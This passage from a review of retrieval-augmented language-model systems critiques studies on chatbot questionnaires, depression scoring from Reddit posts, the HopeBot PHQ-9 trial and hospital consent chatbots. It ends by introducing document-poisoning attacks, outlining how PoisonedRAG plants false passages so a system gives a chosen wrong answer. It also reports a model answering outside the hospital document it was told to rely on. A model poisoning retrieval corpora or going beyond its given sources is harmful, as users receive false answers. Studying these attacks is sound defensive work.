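For the main test, the system drafted agree-or-disagree statements about political trust in the United States, modeled on the World Values Survey. In a simulated pilot study, one model then interviewed 50 invented Americans played by other models. A reviewing model read the transcripts and rewrote ten statements that seemed to cause trouble. Then 238 people recruited online and 13 experts rated the first draft and the rewritten version from 1 to 5.

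| Rating | Online participants: first draft | Online participants: rewritten | Experts: first draft | Experts: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 3.16 | 2.86 | 3.61 | 2.95 |
| Specificity | 2.86 | 3.00 | 2.98 | 2.72 |
| Relevance | 3.62 | 3.58 | 4.17 | 3.94 |
| Bias (lower is better) | 3.50 | 3.48 | 2.83 | 3.13 |

Both groups found the rewritten statements less clear, and the experts also found them more biased. One first-draft statement was about whether Congress shows integrity. Its rewrite covered both ethical standards and transparency, so a respondent who considers Congress ethical but secretive has no good answer. An expert complained that rewritten statements covered two things at once, which is one of the faults the reviewing model was supposed to find.

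These ratings cannot show whether retrieval helped, because both versions were based on the same retrieved material. Also, no one filled in the questionnaire. Two people can both find a statement clear but understand it differently, which only real answers would reveal.

The simulated pilot did slightly better with an established American survey on climate change, which the researchers adapted for South Africa. The pilot led to changes in 5 of the 30 questions, and 118 South Africans rated the new wording 0.10 points clearer, a difference that could be due to chance. With a standard instrument such as the PHQ-9, an assistant should retrieve the items and leave them unchanged, because the published cut-off scores apply to the published wording.

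### Answering security questionnaires

Companies often have to answer long questionnaires from business partners and regulators about how they protect their data. Retrieval seems well suited to this task because the questions overlap between forms and the company's own policies contain most of the answers. Reza, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested this in *RAG for Effective Supply Chain Security Questionnaire Automation* with a system called QuestSecure, using German-language guidelines and questionnaires from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security.

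QuestSecure extracts text from PDFs and spreadsheets, cleans it, cuts it into passages of 150 characters (roughly 25 words), and indexes their embeddings. For each question on the form, the retriever fetches the 20 most similar passages, and the language model Llama 3 writes an answer from them. A final step removes repetition and anything that strays from the question's subject or language.

The researchers compared the answers with reference answers using METEOR, which counts shared words and synonyms, and BertScore, which compares the words' embeddings. For three versions of the system, another language model also rated the answers, apparently out of 5, on points such as faithfulness to the retrieved text.

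| Version | Passage length | METEOR | BertScore (F1) | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 150 | 0.114 | 0.643 | not tested |
| QuestSecure | 150 | 0.139 | 0.692 | 3.5 |
| Longer passages | 512 | 0.138 | 0.687 | 2.1 |
| Longer passages, less repetition among them | 512 | 0.149 | 0.691 | not tested |

The baseline also uses retrieval. According to the paper's list of settings, it differs from QuestSecure only in how it handles spreadsheets, so the comparison doesn't test answering without documents. Reza and colleagues credit longer passages with improving the answers, but the second and third rows don't support this, because the two similarity scores hardly changed and faithfulness fell.

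This is an early result with small models, and the researchers regretted having no access to GPT-4. Current models would probably write better answers, but a wrong answer could still get a high similarity score. If the reference is "Not all laptops are encrypted", the answer "All laptops are encrypted" contains four of its five words but contradicts it.

An answer that matches the reference exactly may still be false. Suppose a company's policy requires encryption on every laptop, so the reference and the system's answer are both "yes". If the IT department has since stopped encrypting contractors' laptops, the answer is grounded in the policy but untrue. The customer is asking what the company does, and the policy records only what it intends to do. A reference answer can also be out of date, and it may commit the company to more than the person signing the form has the authority to promise.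 To measure these problems, someone would have to check the answers against the company's actual practice, and its security and legal staff would have to say which ones they would sign.

The IBM system described in *Usage Governance Advisor* (Daly, Rooney and colleagues, 2024) gives the user a larger part in a similar task. It helps companies complete compliance questionnaires about AI they plan to use. The user describes the intended use, such as a medical chatbot that assesses symptoms. A language model then suggests answers based on that description and a few worked examples, without looking up answers in documents. The user inspects the form and confirms or changes the suggested type of task. This involves someone who knows the plans, but it protects the company only if that person reads the suggestions carefully.

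### Inferring a person's answers from their posts

Several research teams have tried to fill in depression questionnaires for Reddit users, based on what the users wrote on the site. The data come from eRisk, a yearly research competition on detecting mental health risks in online text. Some users completed the Beck Depression Inventory-II (BDI-II), which has 21 items scored from 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 63. The organizers gave researchers these answers along with the users' posts.

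Ravenda, Bahrainian and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs effective psychological assessors?*, worked with 20 of these users from 2019 and 70 from 2020. For each item, their system embeds the four possible answers and retrieves the posts closest to each. It widens the search around an answer for as long as the posts stay about equally dense, so the number of posts varies, averaging 9 to 20 per item depending on the embedding model. A language model then uses these posts to choose a score from 0 to 3.

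The researchers tried 120 combinations of language model, embedding model and prompt on the 20 users from 2019. The best two put 11 of the 20 (55%) in the right severity category (minimal, mild, moderate or severe). The best of 120 attempts on 20 people is bound to look good partly by luck. On the 70 users from 2020, those two combinations got 41%, and an average of three systems got 53%. That average missed the true total score by about 10 points per person, while the mild category is only 6 points wide. It chose the same answer as the user for 40% of the items.

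Both luck and the competition's severity ranges contributed to the drop. The ranges came from an older version of the inventory, in which a total of 12 counts as mild rather than minimal, as it does in the BDI-II. With the correct ranges and the same answers, one of the systems built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 43 to 54% on the 2020 data.

Retrieval did help in this study. When GPT-4o-mini received as many of a user's posts as would fit, instead of a selection for each item, its share of correct categories on the 2019 data fell from 55% to 35%. On the 2020 data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share fell from 47% to 31%. Tang and colleagues reported the opposite for factual questions, which models answered better with the full text. Perhaps the full history was distracting here because most of what people post on Reddit has nothing to do with their sleep or mood.

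Ravenda and colleagues also tested whether a questionnaire is needed. They used an older collection of 52 users labeled as depressed and 349 others, and removed the word "depression" and related terms from posts in which users described their own diagnosis. GPT-4o-mini either judged directly whether a user was depressed or completed the BDI-II, the PHQ-9 or the depression part of the DASS-42. When it completed a questionnaire, the usual cut-off score decided the result. In the table, precision is the share of flagged users who were labeled as depressed, recall is the share of users labeled as depressed who were flagged, and F1 combines the two.

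| Method | Cut-off | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judgment | none | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| DASS-42, depression part | 14 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| BDI-II | 20 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| PHQ-9 | 10 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| All three questionnaires combined | | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

The BDI-II was better than direct judgment on both counts. The PHQ-9 raised far fewer false alarms but missed more than half of the depressed users, which is a serious fault in a screening tool. The table does not prove that one questionnaire suits this method better than another, because the system also searched differently, using the text of the possible answers for the BDI-II and the items for the other two.

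Part of the difficulty is finding the right posts. In 2025, eRisk asked teams to rank 17.6 million sentences from 9,000 users by their relevance to each of the 21 symptoms. *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025* (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 88% of the best system's top ten sentences were relevant if two of three human assessors had to agree, and 51% if all three had to. For feelings of being punished, two assessors accepted 111 sentences, but all three accepted only 33. If people disagree this much about what counts as evidence of a symptom, a model's choice of evidence will also be open to dispute.

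The posts may also be too old. The BDI-II and the PHQ-9 ask about the past two weeks, but these systems choose posts by meaning, not date. In another of the 2025 collections, depressed users' discussions spanned about 1,695 days on average. A three-year-old post about sleepless nights would match the sleep item closely but could give the wrong answer for today.

Newer models have not solved these problems. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Words Are the Voice of the Mind*, reran the method of Ravenda and colleagues on the 70 users from 2020. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the users' own answers on 41% of the items, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the earlier study, but it put only 23% of users in the right category. A model with 8 billion parameters matched fewer items (33%) but put more users in the right category (36%). Most models favored scores of 0 and 1, while the smaller ones gave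 more 1s and 2s, which may have brought their totals closer to the users' own. A scoring bias can therefore make a system's totals more accurate even if the system interprets the posts no better.

The same researchers built a system, UMer, that summarizes the user's whole posting history and then searches it with several rewordings of each item. With GPT-5.2, UMer put 40% of the users in the right category. Using a standard search instead lowered this to 31%, and leaving out the summary lowered it to 29%. Passages retrieved for one item at a time seem to miss information that the full history contains.

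### Interviewing simulated people

In 2025, eRisk added a task in which a system holds a conversation instead of searching old posts. The system talks with a language model trained on real users' writing to simulate a person with a certain level of depression. It has to estimate the person's BDI-II total and name up to four main symptoms, without asking directly about depression. According to the competition's CLEF page, there were 12 simulated people in 2025 and 20 in 2026, when the organizers released them on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

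Two eRisk 2025 entries did not use retrieval, so they serve only as a comparison. In *DS@GT at eRisk 2025*, Miyaguchi, Guecha and colleagues (2025) used one long prompt for both the interview and the scoring. In *SINAI at eRisk@CLEF 2025*, Marmol-Romero, Garcia-Vega and colleagues (2025) used one model to talk and another to score.

Gong and Guecha (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at eRisk 2026*, used retrieval only to choose questions. Their system has 12 prepared opening questions and 17 follow-ups. It picks the first unused opener about a symptom that is still uncertain, then uses BM25, the keyword method, to match the person's reply to a follow-up. These prepared questions cover two or three turns of the interview, and a language model writes the rest. The system uses no documents as evidence for the scores.

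| Entry | Use of retrieval | Simulated people | Right severity category | Average error in the total | Main symptoms found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miyaguchi and colleagues | None | 12 | 50% | 6.9 points | 27% |
| Marmol-Romero and colleagues | None | 12 | 58% | 4.4 points | 29% |
| Gong and Guecha | Chooses questions | 20 | 55% | 5.9 points | 19% |

The table gives each team's run with the smallest error in the total. The simulated people changed between the two years, so the 2026 figures are not directly comparable with the others. They also don't isolate the effect of the prepared questions. Gong and Guecha's version without those questions had a larger error, 7.3 points, but it also used a different interviewer model and half as many interviews per person.

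The last column matters more than the error in the total. Picking four of the 21 symptoms at random would find 19% of the main ones on average. Gong and Guecha's best run had the third-smallest error of all complete entries that year, but it named the main symptoms no better than chance. Errors on individual items can cancel out in a total, so a good total is weak evidence that a system has identified the person's symptoms correctly. A clinician would learn little from the total about whether the main problem is guilt or poor sleep.

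The scorers were also inconsistent. Miyaguchi and colleagues gave four models the same prompt and got average totals of about 11 from GPT-4o and 28 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the difference between minimal and moderate depression. The models also struggled to add up their own item scores, with Gemini 2.5 Pro getting the sum right 61% of the time and GPT-4o 23%. Newer models may add better, but there is no reason to use a language model for a sum that ordinary code can do reliably.

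The simulated people also had faults. When asked whether they had been harder on themselves than usual, one said no in one session and yes in another. Another, whose true total was 6, scored 28 with one version of Gong and Guecha's system and about 20 with the other. The researchers blame the difficulty of getting candid answers from evasive characters. The ban on direct questions also makes the task a poor model for administering the PHQ-9, where the assistant should ask every item as written and record the reply.

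### When missing evidence counts as zero

The systems in these studies had to score every symptom, even when a person's posts did not mention it. A person who never posts about their appetite may have a normal appetite or may just not write about it. In the prompt that Marmol-Romero and colleagues gave their scoring model, every symptom starts at 0, and a symptom that the model cannot score reliably also gets a 0. On the BDI-II, however, a 0 means that the person does not have the symptom.

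Suppose somebody would score 2 on six of the PHQ-9's nine items and 1 on the other three, for a total of 15, but their posts contain evidence about only four of the items scored 2. A system that fills the gaps with zeros reports a total of 8, below the cut-off of 10, so the screening misses them. An accurate report would give 8 points from four items and list the other five as unanswered, so the total could be anything from 8 to 23.

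This may partly explain why the PHQ-9 missed so many depressed users in the Reddit experiment. Ravenda and colleagues note that their method sometimes finds too little evidence and then tends not to assign a diagnosis. Xu and colleagues warn that UMer may underestimate severe cases for the same reason.

To fill the gaps, Gong and Guecha's system can infer the score for a symptom the interview never covered from up to three related symptoms, provided that their scores are high and the scoring model's confidence in them is high. For example, it infers a missing sadness score from the scores for loss of pleasure, pessimism and crying. This makes the total less likely to be too low, but it also adds answers the person never gave, so anyone who uses the result would need to see which answers were inferred.

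They made an exception for four sensitive items, including suicidal thoughts, which stay at zero unless the conversation covers them. The system has no prepared question about suicidal thoughts. In the 2025 experiment by Miyaguchi and colleagues, the four models agreed almost perfectly on this item, and the researchers suggest this is because people express the symptom unambiguously. But the prompt discouraged the models from probing sensitive subjects, so they may have agreed only because none of them asked about it. The last item of the PHQ-9 is about thoughts of death and self-harm, and an assistant that records both "no" and "not asked" as zero could hide the fact that someone has these thoughts.

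## Trials in which people used the assistant

Trials can show whether real people understand a question, finish the conversation or trust the result, which tests with simulated respondents cannot. What a trial can show depends on what the researchers compared the assistant with. Comparing a chatbot with a form that people fill in themselves can show whether the two give similar scores, but not whether either score is correct or whether retrieval made any difference.

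Researchers at University College London built HopeBot, a chatbot that administers the PHQ-9 by text or voice, in English or Mandarin. *Feasibility and user evaluation of HopeBot* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with adults in the UK and China in March and April 2025, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. Newer models would probably hold a better conversation, but they would not fill the gaps in the trial's design.

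### One turn with HopeBot

HopeBot's system instructions, rather than retrieved text, control how it asks the questionnaire's nine items and interprets the replies. For the surrounding conversation, it retrieves material from a corpus that includes 34 transcripts of cognitive behavioral therapy sessions, a therapist's manual, English and Chinese collections of supportive exchanges, and helpline directories. The researchers cut this material into 512-token passages with a 20% overlap and divided them among three stores, for therapy, emotional support and helplines. The stores contain no participants' answers, so a search cannot reveal one person's answers to another, which could happen in a system that indexes patients' records.

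Suppose HopeBot asks how often the respondent has had trouble sleeping, and the respondent replies "maybe sometimes?", Guo and colleagues' example of a vague answer. The system embeds this reply, without earlier messages, and uses it as the search query. Each of the three stores returns its two closest passages. HopeBot has no minimum similarity score or reranker, so all six passages go into the context with the system instructions and the full conversation. GPT-4o must then assign the reply to one of four response categories, A to D, but it fits none of them clearly, so GPT-4o asks the respondent to choose from the standard options. If the respondent answers "several days", the system searches again with those two words, and GPT-4o assigns category B. Ordinary program code converts B to 1 point and later adds up the nine scores.

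The search probably contributes little to a turn like this. Neither "maybe sometimes?" nor "several days" mentions sleep, so the closest passages may be about something else. Query rewriting would help, but HopeBot searches with the unchanged reply. It also sets no minimum score, so it adds two helpline passages to the context at every turn, even if the respondent has just said they sleep well. GPT-4o can infer the subject from the conversation, but it also receives up to about 3,000 tokens of text that may be irrelevant. The trial did not measure whether this text affected the categories GPT-4o chose.

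Retrieval can help more when a person describes a problem or asks for help, because the query then has some content. But participants never saw the passages HopeBot retrieved, so they could not check its explanations against the sources.

### Three phases and a crisis trigger

A session begins with up to 20 turns of open conversation, meant to put the respondent at ease. HopeBot then asks the PHQ-9 items in their standard order. Afterwards, it gives the respondent a summary with the score for each item, the total, the severity category and some recommendations. Ten internal test sessions took about 25 minutes on average, compared with two or three minutes for the form. Most participants found the move from conversation to questionnaire natural, but some called it abrupt or rushed.

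The team's preprint, *Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2025), describes the crisis safeguards. The system looks for preset keywords that suggest self-harm or acute distress. If it finds one, it interrupts the session, gives a scripted message of support and refers the person to the helplines Samaritans and Shout in the UK, or to major psychiatric hospitals in China. Because the message is scripted, neither the model nor a badly chosen passage can change it.

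Keywords are a weak way to detect a crisis because people can describe one without using any of the listed words. For example, someone who answers "several days" to the last item of the PHQ-9 has disclosed thoughts of death or self-harm without using a keyword. Checking the item's score would catch this answer however the person phrased it. The trial's results don't include how often the trigger fired, missed a crisis or raised a false alarm. Participants reported that when they disclosed intense emotions, HopeBot often repeated that it was not a licensed psychologist and told them to seek professional help.

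### What the scores mean

Respondents to the PHQ-9 rate how often each of nine problems has bothered them over the past two weeks. "Not at all" scores 0, "several days" 1, "more than half the days" 2 and "nearly every day" 3. The total falls into one of five severity categories. The table also shows how many of the trial's participants were in each category.

| Total | Severity | Participants: form | Participants: HopeBot |
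|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Minimal or none | 51 | 48 |
| 5–9 | Mild | 42 | 47 |
| 10–14 | Moderate | 25 | 24 |
| 15–19 | Moderately severe | 9 | 9 |
| 20–27 | Severe | 5 | 4 |

A total of 10 or more usually counts as a positive screen, which is a reason for a fuller assessment, not a diagnosis. According to Guo and colleagues, self-administered screening detects about 80% of people with depression and correctly clears about 85% of those without it. If 50 people in a group of 1,000 were depressed, the questionnaire would flag 40 of them and about 143 of the other 950, so only about 22% of the people flagged would be depressed. A chatbot that reproduced the form's scores perfectly would make the same errors.

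Code should do the scoring, because GPT-4o, which HopeBot uses, usually got the sum wrong when Miyaguchi and colleagues had it add up its own item scores. In HopeBot, the model only chooses the category, and code converts it to points and calculates the total. The published paper explicitly describes this code, though the preprint does not mention it.

Correct addition does not help if the model has misread the answer. If someone says they sleep badly "most nights" and GPT-4o records "nearly every day" when they meant "more than half the days", the total will be one point too high. GPT-4o also wrote HopeBot's final summary, including the severity category, so in principle it could mislabel a total of 10 as mild. It would be safer for code to look up the category too, and to track which items the person has answered. The model would then only have to explain items and ask for clarification.

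### How closely the scores agreed

The researchers enrolled 191 people and analyzed 132. Each participant completed the PHQ-9 first alone and then with HopeBot in the same session. The two totals were identical for 59 people (45%), and the median difference was one point. HopeBot's scores were neither higher nor lower on average, and for about 95% of people the two totals differed by roughly four points or less.

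The main measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which was 0.92. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between people, as opposed to differences between two scores for the same person:

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance within people)

The published figures imply a variance of about 27 between people and 2.3 within them, which gives an ICC of 27/(27 + 2.3) = 0.92. The ICC therefore depends on how much participants' scores vary as well as on how well the chatbot works. If the variance between people were only 9, the same errors would give 9/(9 + 2.3) = 0.80. This probably explains why the ICC was only 0.85 among participants who scored below 10 on the form and 0.79 among the rest, although the size of the discrepancies did not differ significantly between the two groups.

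With HopeBot, 37 of the 132 participants (28%) moved into a neighboring severity category. The preprint and the published paper give the same percentage. Guo and colleagues correctly describe these as minor variations in score, but a one-point change from 9 to 10 moves a person from mild to moderate and from a negative screen to a positive one. An example with five invented respondents shows how the ICC can be high even when people change category.

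| Respondent | Form | Chatbot | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Minimal both times |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | Minimal, then mild |
| 3 | 9 | 10 | Mild, then moderate |
| 4 | 14 | 15 | Moderate, then moderately severe |
| 5 | 21 | 21 | Severe both times |

Three of the five people change category, even though no score changes by more than a point and the ICC is above 0.99. In the trial, 73 people had different totals on the form and with HopeBot, and half of them changed category. There were 39 positive screens with the form and 37 with HopeBot, but more than two people may have crossed the cut-off, because moves in opposite directions cancel out in these counts.

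HopeBot did not necessarily cause the changes, because people may also change an answer or two when they repeat a form. The trial had no group that filled in the same form twice, so nobody can tell how much of the 28% is ordinary inconsistency.

Raters can also agree on total scores while disagreeing on individual items. In *A Cautious Integration With AI in the Clinic*, ChatGPT-4o scored transcripts of interviews with ten simulated patients on the Hamilton scale, a 21-item measure of depression that clinicians normally score. The paper reports an intraclass correlation coefficient of 0.97 for the model's totals, but perfect agreement on only 2 items, compared with 11 for the expert raters.

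Of 75 participants who compared HopeBot's score with their own, 53 (71%) trusted HopeBot's more, 14 trusted their own more and 8 trusted both equally. The researchers did not ask most of the people whose two scores were identical, so the 71% does not apply to all 132 participants. Participants' confidence in a score is also poor evidence that it is accurate. People who preferred HopeBot's score often mentioned its detailed guidance, while some who preferred their own said that the chatbot's prompts made them overthink.

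### What the HopeBot trial could not test

Guo and colleagues suggest that retrieval makes HopeBot's answers more reliable, but they did not compare it with a version without retrieval. GPT-4o might have done just as well with the same instructions and no documents. Of the 44 participants who asked what an item meant or how the scoring worked, 41 found the explanation helpful, but GPT-4o can probably explain a phrase like "little interest or pleasure in doing things" without retrieving any documents.

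People may also like a chatbot for reasons unrelated to retrieval. In *User Experience of a Chatbot Questionnaire Versus a Regular Computer Questionnaire* (te Pas, Rutten and colleagues, 2020), 40 hospital patients answered identical questions in both formats. The chatbot did not attempt intelligent conversation, but the patients favored it in 47% of their ratings and the computer form in 8%. They also thought the chatbot was faster, although it took about as long. It ran on a tablet, which may have been part of the appeal. In the HopeBot trial, 92 of the 132 participants preferred the chatbot to completing the form alone, which could also be due to the chat format. But Guo and colleagues cite an earlier PHQ-9 chatbot, Marcus, that only 18% of its users preferred to the form.

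The trial also had no clinician's assessment to compare with either score. If someone understated their symptoms both on the form and to HopeBot, the two scores would agree and both would be wrong. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their result as agreement between formats, not evidence of diagnostic accuracy.

Another problem is that everyone completed the form first. People could remember their answers to its nine questions and repeat them, which would make the agreement look better than it was. In the hospital study, te Pas and colleagues alternated the order and found that patients completed the second questionnaire faster, whichever it was. The chatbot took 8.6 minutes when it came first and 6.9 when it came second. These figures measure time rather than answers, but they show that familiarity carries over. Alternating the order would have let Guo and colleagues check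 for such an effect, though not remove it. A gap of several days would make answers harder to remember, but symptoms could change in the meantime.

The analysis also left out 59 of the 191 people enrolled, or 31%. Of these, 32 completed less than 80% of the questionnaire, 12 gave incoherent or AI-generated responses, and 15 gave empty answers to the open questions, such as "good" or "helpful". These rules are sensible for a survey, but people who give up or answer in one word may be the ones for whom a 25-minute conversation works badly, and a clinic cannot exclude them. The remaining participants were mostly young, about 89% had a degree, and only two had no experience with language models.

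Participants entered both of their totals in the survey themselves, so mistakes in copying or remembering a number could have made the agreement look better or worse than it was.

### ChatGPT with and without a hospital's document

A study in Berlin did include a version without retrieval, although for a different task. In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, Donner, Knauer and colleagues (2025) studied 36 patients who were about to have a hip replacement and had to give informed consent. After a doctor had explained the operation, 12 patients asked the doctor their questions, 12 asked GPT-4o without documents, and 12 asked GPT-4o with retrieval from the hospital's document on the procedure. In both chatbot groups, a doctor typed in the questions, read the answers aloud word for word and corrected any errors at the end.

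| | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 39 | 52 |
| Answers with false or misleading content | 15 (38%) | 5 (10%) |
| Of these, potentially harmful | 1 | 2 |
| Average length of an answer | 283 words | 91 words |

One of the potentially harmful answers was about a dislocated hip. It described taking an X-ray after putting the joint back in place, but doctors need to take one beforehand to rule out a fracture.

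The fall from 38 to 10% is the most direct evidence from these trials that retrieval helps, but part of it may have come from the answers being shorter, which left less room for mistakes. Per thousand words, the version without retrieval gave about 1.4 faulty answers and the version with retrieval about 1.1, a much smaller difference. A patient is still better off with a short, correct answer, but asking the assistant for shorter answers might have achieved part of the improvement without any documents.

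Also, only the retrieval version was instructed to rely solely on the hospital's document. The doctors judged accuracy partly against the hospital's own procedures, which the document described, so the retrieval version had access to some of the criteria used to judge it. For example, the doctors counted one answer as mildly wrong because it recommended a pillow between the legs after surgery, which current surgical techniques have made unnecessary. Following local practice is an advantage for a hospital assistant, but it is not the same as having better medical knowledge.

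In four of the five faulty answers with retrieval, the document did not contain the information the patient had asked for. The model answered anyway, despite the instruction to use only the document. Joren and colleagues found the same tendency in benchmark tests. The trial's researchers later used these failures to improve the document.

The evidence on satisfaction is weaker. Patients with the retrieval version were significantly more satisfied after using the chatbot than before, and patients with the other version were not. But the researchers tested each group separately, so this does not show that one group became more satisfied than the other. By the end, all three groups were about equally satisfied with how well informed they felt.

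Donner and colleagues assigned the patients in order of arrival, not at random. The first 12 saw only the doctor, the next 12 used the chatbot without retrieval, and the last 12 used it with retrieval. Anything that changed over the three months, such as the doctors' experience with the chatbot, could have affected the comparison. Patients asked the chatbots more questions than they asked the doctor, but they preferred a human doctor with less accurate information to an AI system alone with better information.

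### A chatbot before a CT scan

In *Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Powered Chatbot for Pre-CT Informed Consent*, Busch, Kaibel and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot that answers questions about CT scans using passages from a hospital's information sheets. They randomly assigned 86 patients in Munich to two groups, which makes the groups easier to compare. One group of 43 used the chatbot, rated it and then spoke to a doctor, as the law requires. The other 43 spoke only to a doctor and rated that conversation.

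On ten-point scales, patients rated the clarity of the information at 8.6 with the chatbot and 8.9 with the doctor, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The doctor left patients with fewer worries, scoring 8.3 on that question to the chatbot's 6.5. But the chatbot group gave its rating before seeing the doctor, so the result does not mean that patients who used both went into the scan more worried.

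The later conversation with the doctor took a median of 120 seconds in the chatbot group and 195 seconds in the other group. Over 30 patients a day, a caseload Busch and colleagues use as an example, this would save a doctor roughly 38 minutes. That figure excludes the time patients spent with the chatbot and the time of any staff who helped them use the tablet.

This trial compared a chatbot with a doctor, so it cannot show what retrieval added either. It also measured how well patients felt they understood the scan but did not test what they knew, so a patient who had misunderstood a risk could still have given the chatbot the top rating for clarity. Two radiologists read every chat and rated all of them as up to date and consistent with the scientific evidence. Their ratings support the accuracy of the answers but do not show whether patients understood them.

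### Follow-up questions and the tendency to agree

HopeBot has to sort open-ended replies into categories, but the trial did not test how well it does this. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar step in a survey of about 1,800 Americans on politics, the economy, news and work. The chatbot used categories listed in its instructions, not retrieved documents. The researchers randomly assigned people to a survey without follow-up questions, one in which the chatbot proposed a category and asked whether it was right, or one in which it asked for more detail.

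The table shows how often people accepted the category the chatbot proposed and how often human coders agreed with its choice in a sample of 100 responses per question.

| Question | Respondents agreed | Human coders agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Most important national issue | 95.9% | 79.7% |
| Whether the economy is good or bad | 96.2% | 90.9% |
| Reason for that opinion | 96.2% | 66.7% |
| Preferred news source | 93.0% | 60.9% |
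| Occupation | 91.8% | 77.9% |

The gap between respondents and coders averages about 20 points. Barari and colleagues attribute it to acquiescence bias, people's tendency to agree with what an interviewer suggests. Respondents chose "none of the above" less than 5% of the time, while coders used it for 10 to 40% of answers. Some of the disagreements may be the coders' mistakes, since respondents know better than coders what they meant.

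If a PHQ-9 chatbot asks "So that would be several days?", many people may agree even if another option fits better. Showing all four options again, as HopeBot does after a vague answer, avoids suggesting one of them. The chatbot in the survey used an old model from the GPT-3 family. A newer one would probably choose better categories, but it would not remove people's tendency to agree.

Requests for more detail made people's answers on national issues and the economy more specific and better explained. They also lengthened the average survey from three minutes to six and made people 2 to 3 percentage points more likely to drop out at the first question. These drawbacks may be acceptable in an opinion survey. On the PHQ-9, extra detail affects the score only if it changes the category, so follow-up questions are worth asking only when an answer is unclear.

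### The wider record

*Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* (Morales Gil, Marti-Estevez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies. For depression and anxiety, it reports that language models detected 84 to 93% of cases and ruled out the condition in 80 to 96% of people who didn't have it. The review was published in October 2026, but its search ended in May 2025, so it doesn't include HopeBot or anything else published after that.

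These figures also include many studies in which a model analyzed existing text, such as diaries, interview transcripts or medical records, instead of talking with people. Only one entry in the review's table of studies mentions RAG, and that study used transcripts of interviews with ten people. The review therefore provides almost no evidence about whether retrieval helps people complete a questionnaire.

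Performance varied widely with the method. In one study of trauma after childbirth, ChatGPT detected only 20% of cases when it judged women's written accounts directly, while a classifier trained on embeddings of the accounts detected 85%. Morales Gil and colleagues rated the risk of bias as moderate in several important respects, including how studies selected their participants.

The review also includes a pilot study of a screening chatbot called Tabatha. Of the 329 participants, 222 used the chatbot and 168 of those completed the PHQ-9, which is about half of the people who started the study. Agreement figures such as HopeBot's 0.92 cover only people who finish the questionnaire.

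### Does explaining an item change the questionnaire?

The PHQ-9's cut-off of 10 comes from studies in which everyone received the same items in the same order with the same response options. Golden and Aboujaoude (2026), in *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*, argue that a language model may change how people answer if it paraphrases the items, reorders them or surrounds them with conversation. They include HopeBot among the chatbots that raise this issue, and want scores from these chatbots treated as provisional until studies have compared them with scores from the standard format.

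An explanation can change the meaning of a questionnaire item even when its wording stays the same. One PHQ-9 item is about feeling tired or having little energy. If a chatbot adds "for example, struggling to get up for work", a retired person may answer "not at all" because the example does not apply to them. Examples can also raise a score by reminding people of symptoms they would otherwise have overlooked. Some HopeBot participants praised the examples for clarifying their emotions, so the examples may well have affected their answers.

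The argument for explaining items is that people can understand the same wording differently. One person may take "several days" in the past two weeks to mean two days, and another may take it to mean six. Barari and colleagues cite 1997 research by Schober and Conrad, who found that people misunderstood survey questions less often when interviewers could clarify them. Clinicians who administer the PHQ-9 in person also clarify answers. A third of HopeBot's participants asked for help with an item or the scoring, and some of them would have had to guess on a paper form.

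*Internal structure and factorial invariance of the Patient Health Questionnaire −9*, a study of a large Argentine sample, reports that the items related to one another in the same way across the formats in which people completed the questionnaire. This is some evidence that moving the PHQ-9 from paper to a screen or the telephone does little harm. It does not cover a chatbot that rewords the items or discusses them with the respondent.

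Rewording seems riskier. In one study in the review by Morales Gil and colleagues, ChatGPT-4 generated its own versions of the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7, a seven-item anxiety questionnaire, and researchers gave them to 200 people. The ICCs with the originals were 0.80 for the PHQ-9 and 0.70 for the GAD-7. The best cut-off for the new PHQ-9 was still 10 or more, but for the new GAD-7 it was 7 or more, whereas the usual cut-off for the original is 10. Using the usual cut-off on the new GAD-7 would have missed people whom the original flags. A reworded questionnaire may therefore need its own cut-off, and the chatbot's developers would have to test it to find out.

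The two sides disagree more in principle than in practice, because a chatbot can explain the items without changing them. It could show each item word for word with the four standard options and explain it only if the person asks. This would also be a better use of retrieval than HopeBot's, since the corpus could hold one approved explanation per item, and everyone who asked about an item would get the same text. After explaining an item, the chatbot would repeat the original wording and record that it had given help, so researchers could check whether people who received explanations scored differently.

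Even this design would need a trial to show that its scores are equivalent to the form's. The trial should report how many people score on different sides of the cut-off of 10 when they use the form and then the chatbot, and how many do so when they fill in the form twice.

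## Laboratory tests of poisoned documents

In the trials, researchers or hospital staff chose the documents. To test knowledge poisoning, in which an attacker adds some too, researchers plant false documents in a copy of a corpus, ask the system questions, and count how often the answers change as intended.

Document poisoning is the most studied kind of attack on RAG. The security survey by Xu and colleagues, which covers research up to April 2026, includes 64 papers that mainly present attacks. In 42 of them, the attacker tampers with the corpus before retrieval. In most of the others, the attacker tries to extract private records.

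### PoisonedRAG

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for most later tests. The attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, for example that Tim Cook is the chief executive of OpenAI. The attacker can add five passages to the corpus for each question but cannot read the rest of the corpus or use the system's language model. In the main version, the attacker has no access to the retriever either. The attack succeeds if the system's reply contains the chosen wrong answer.

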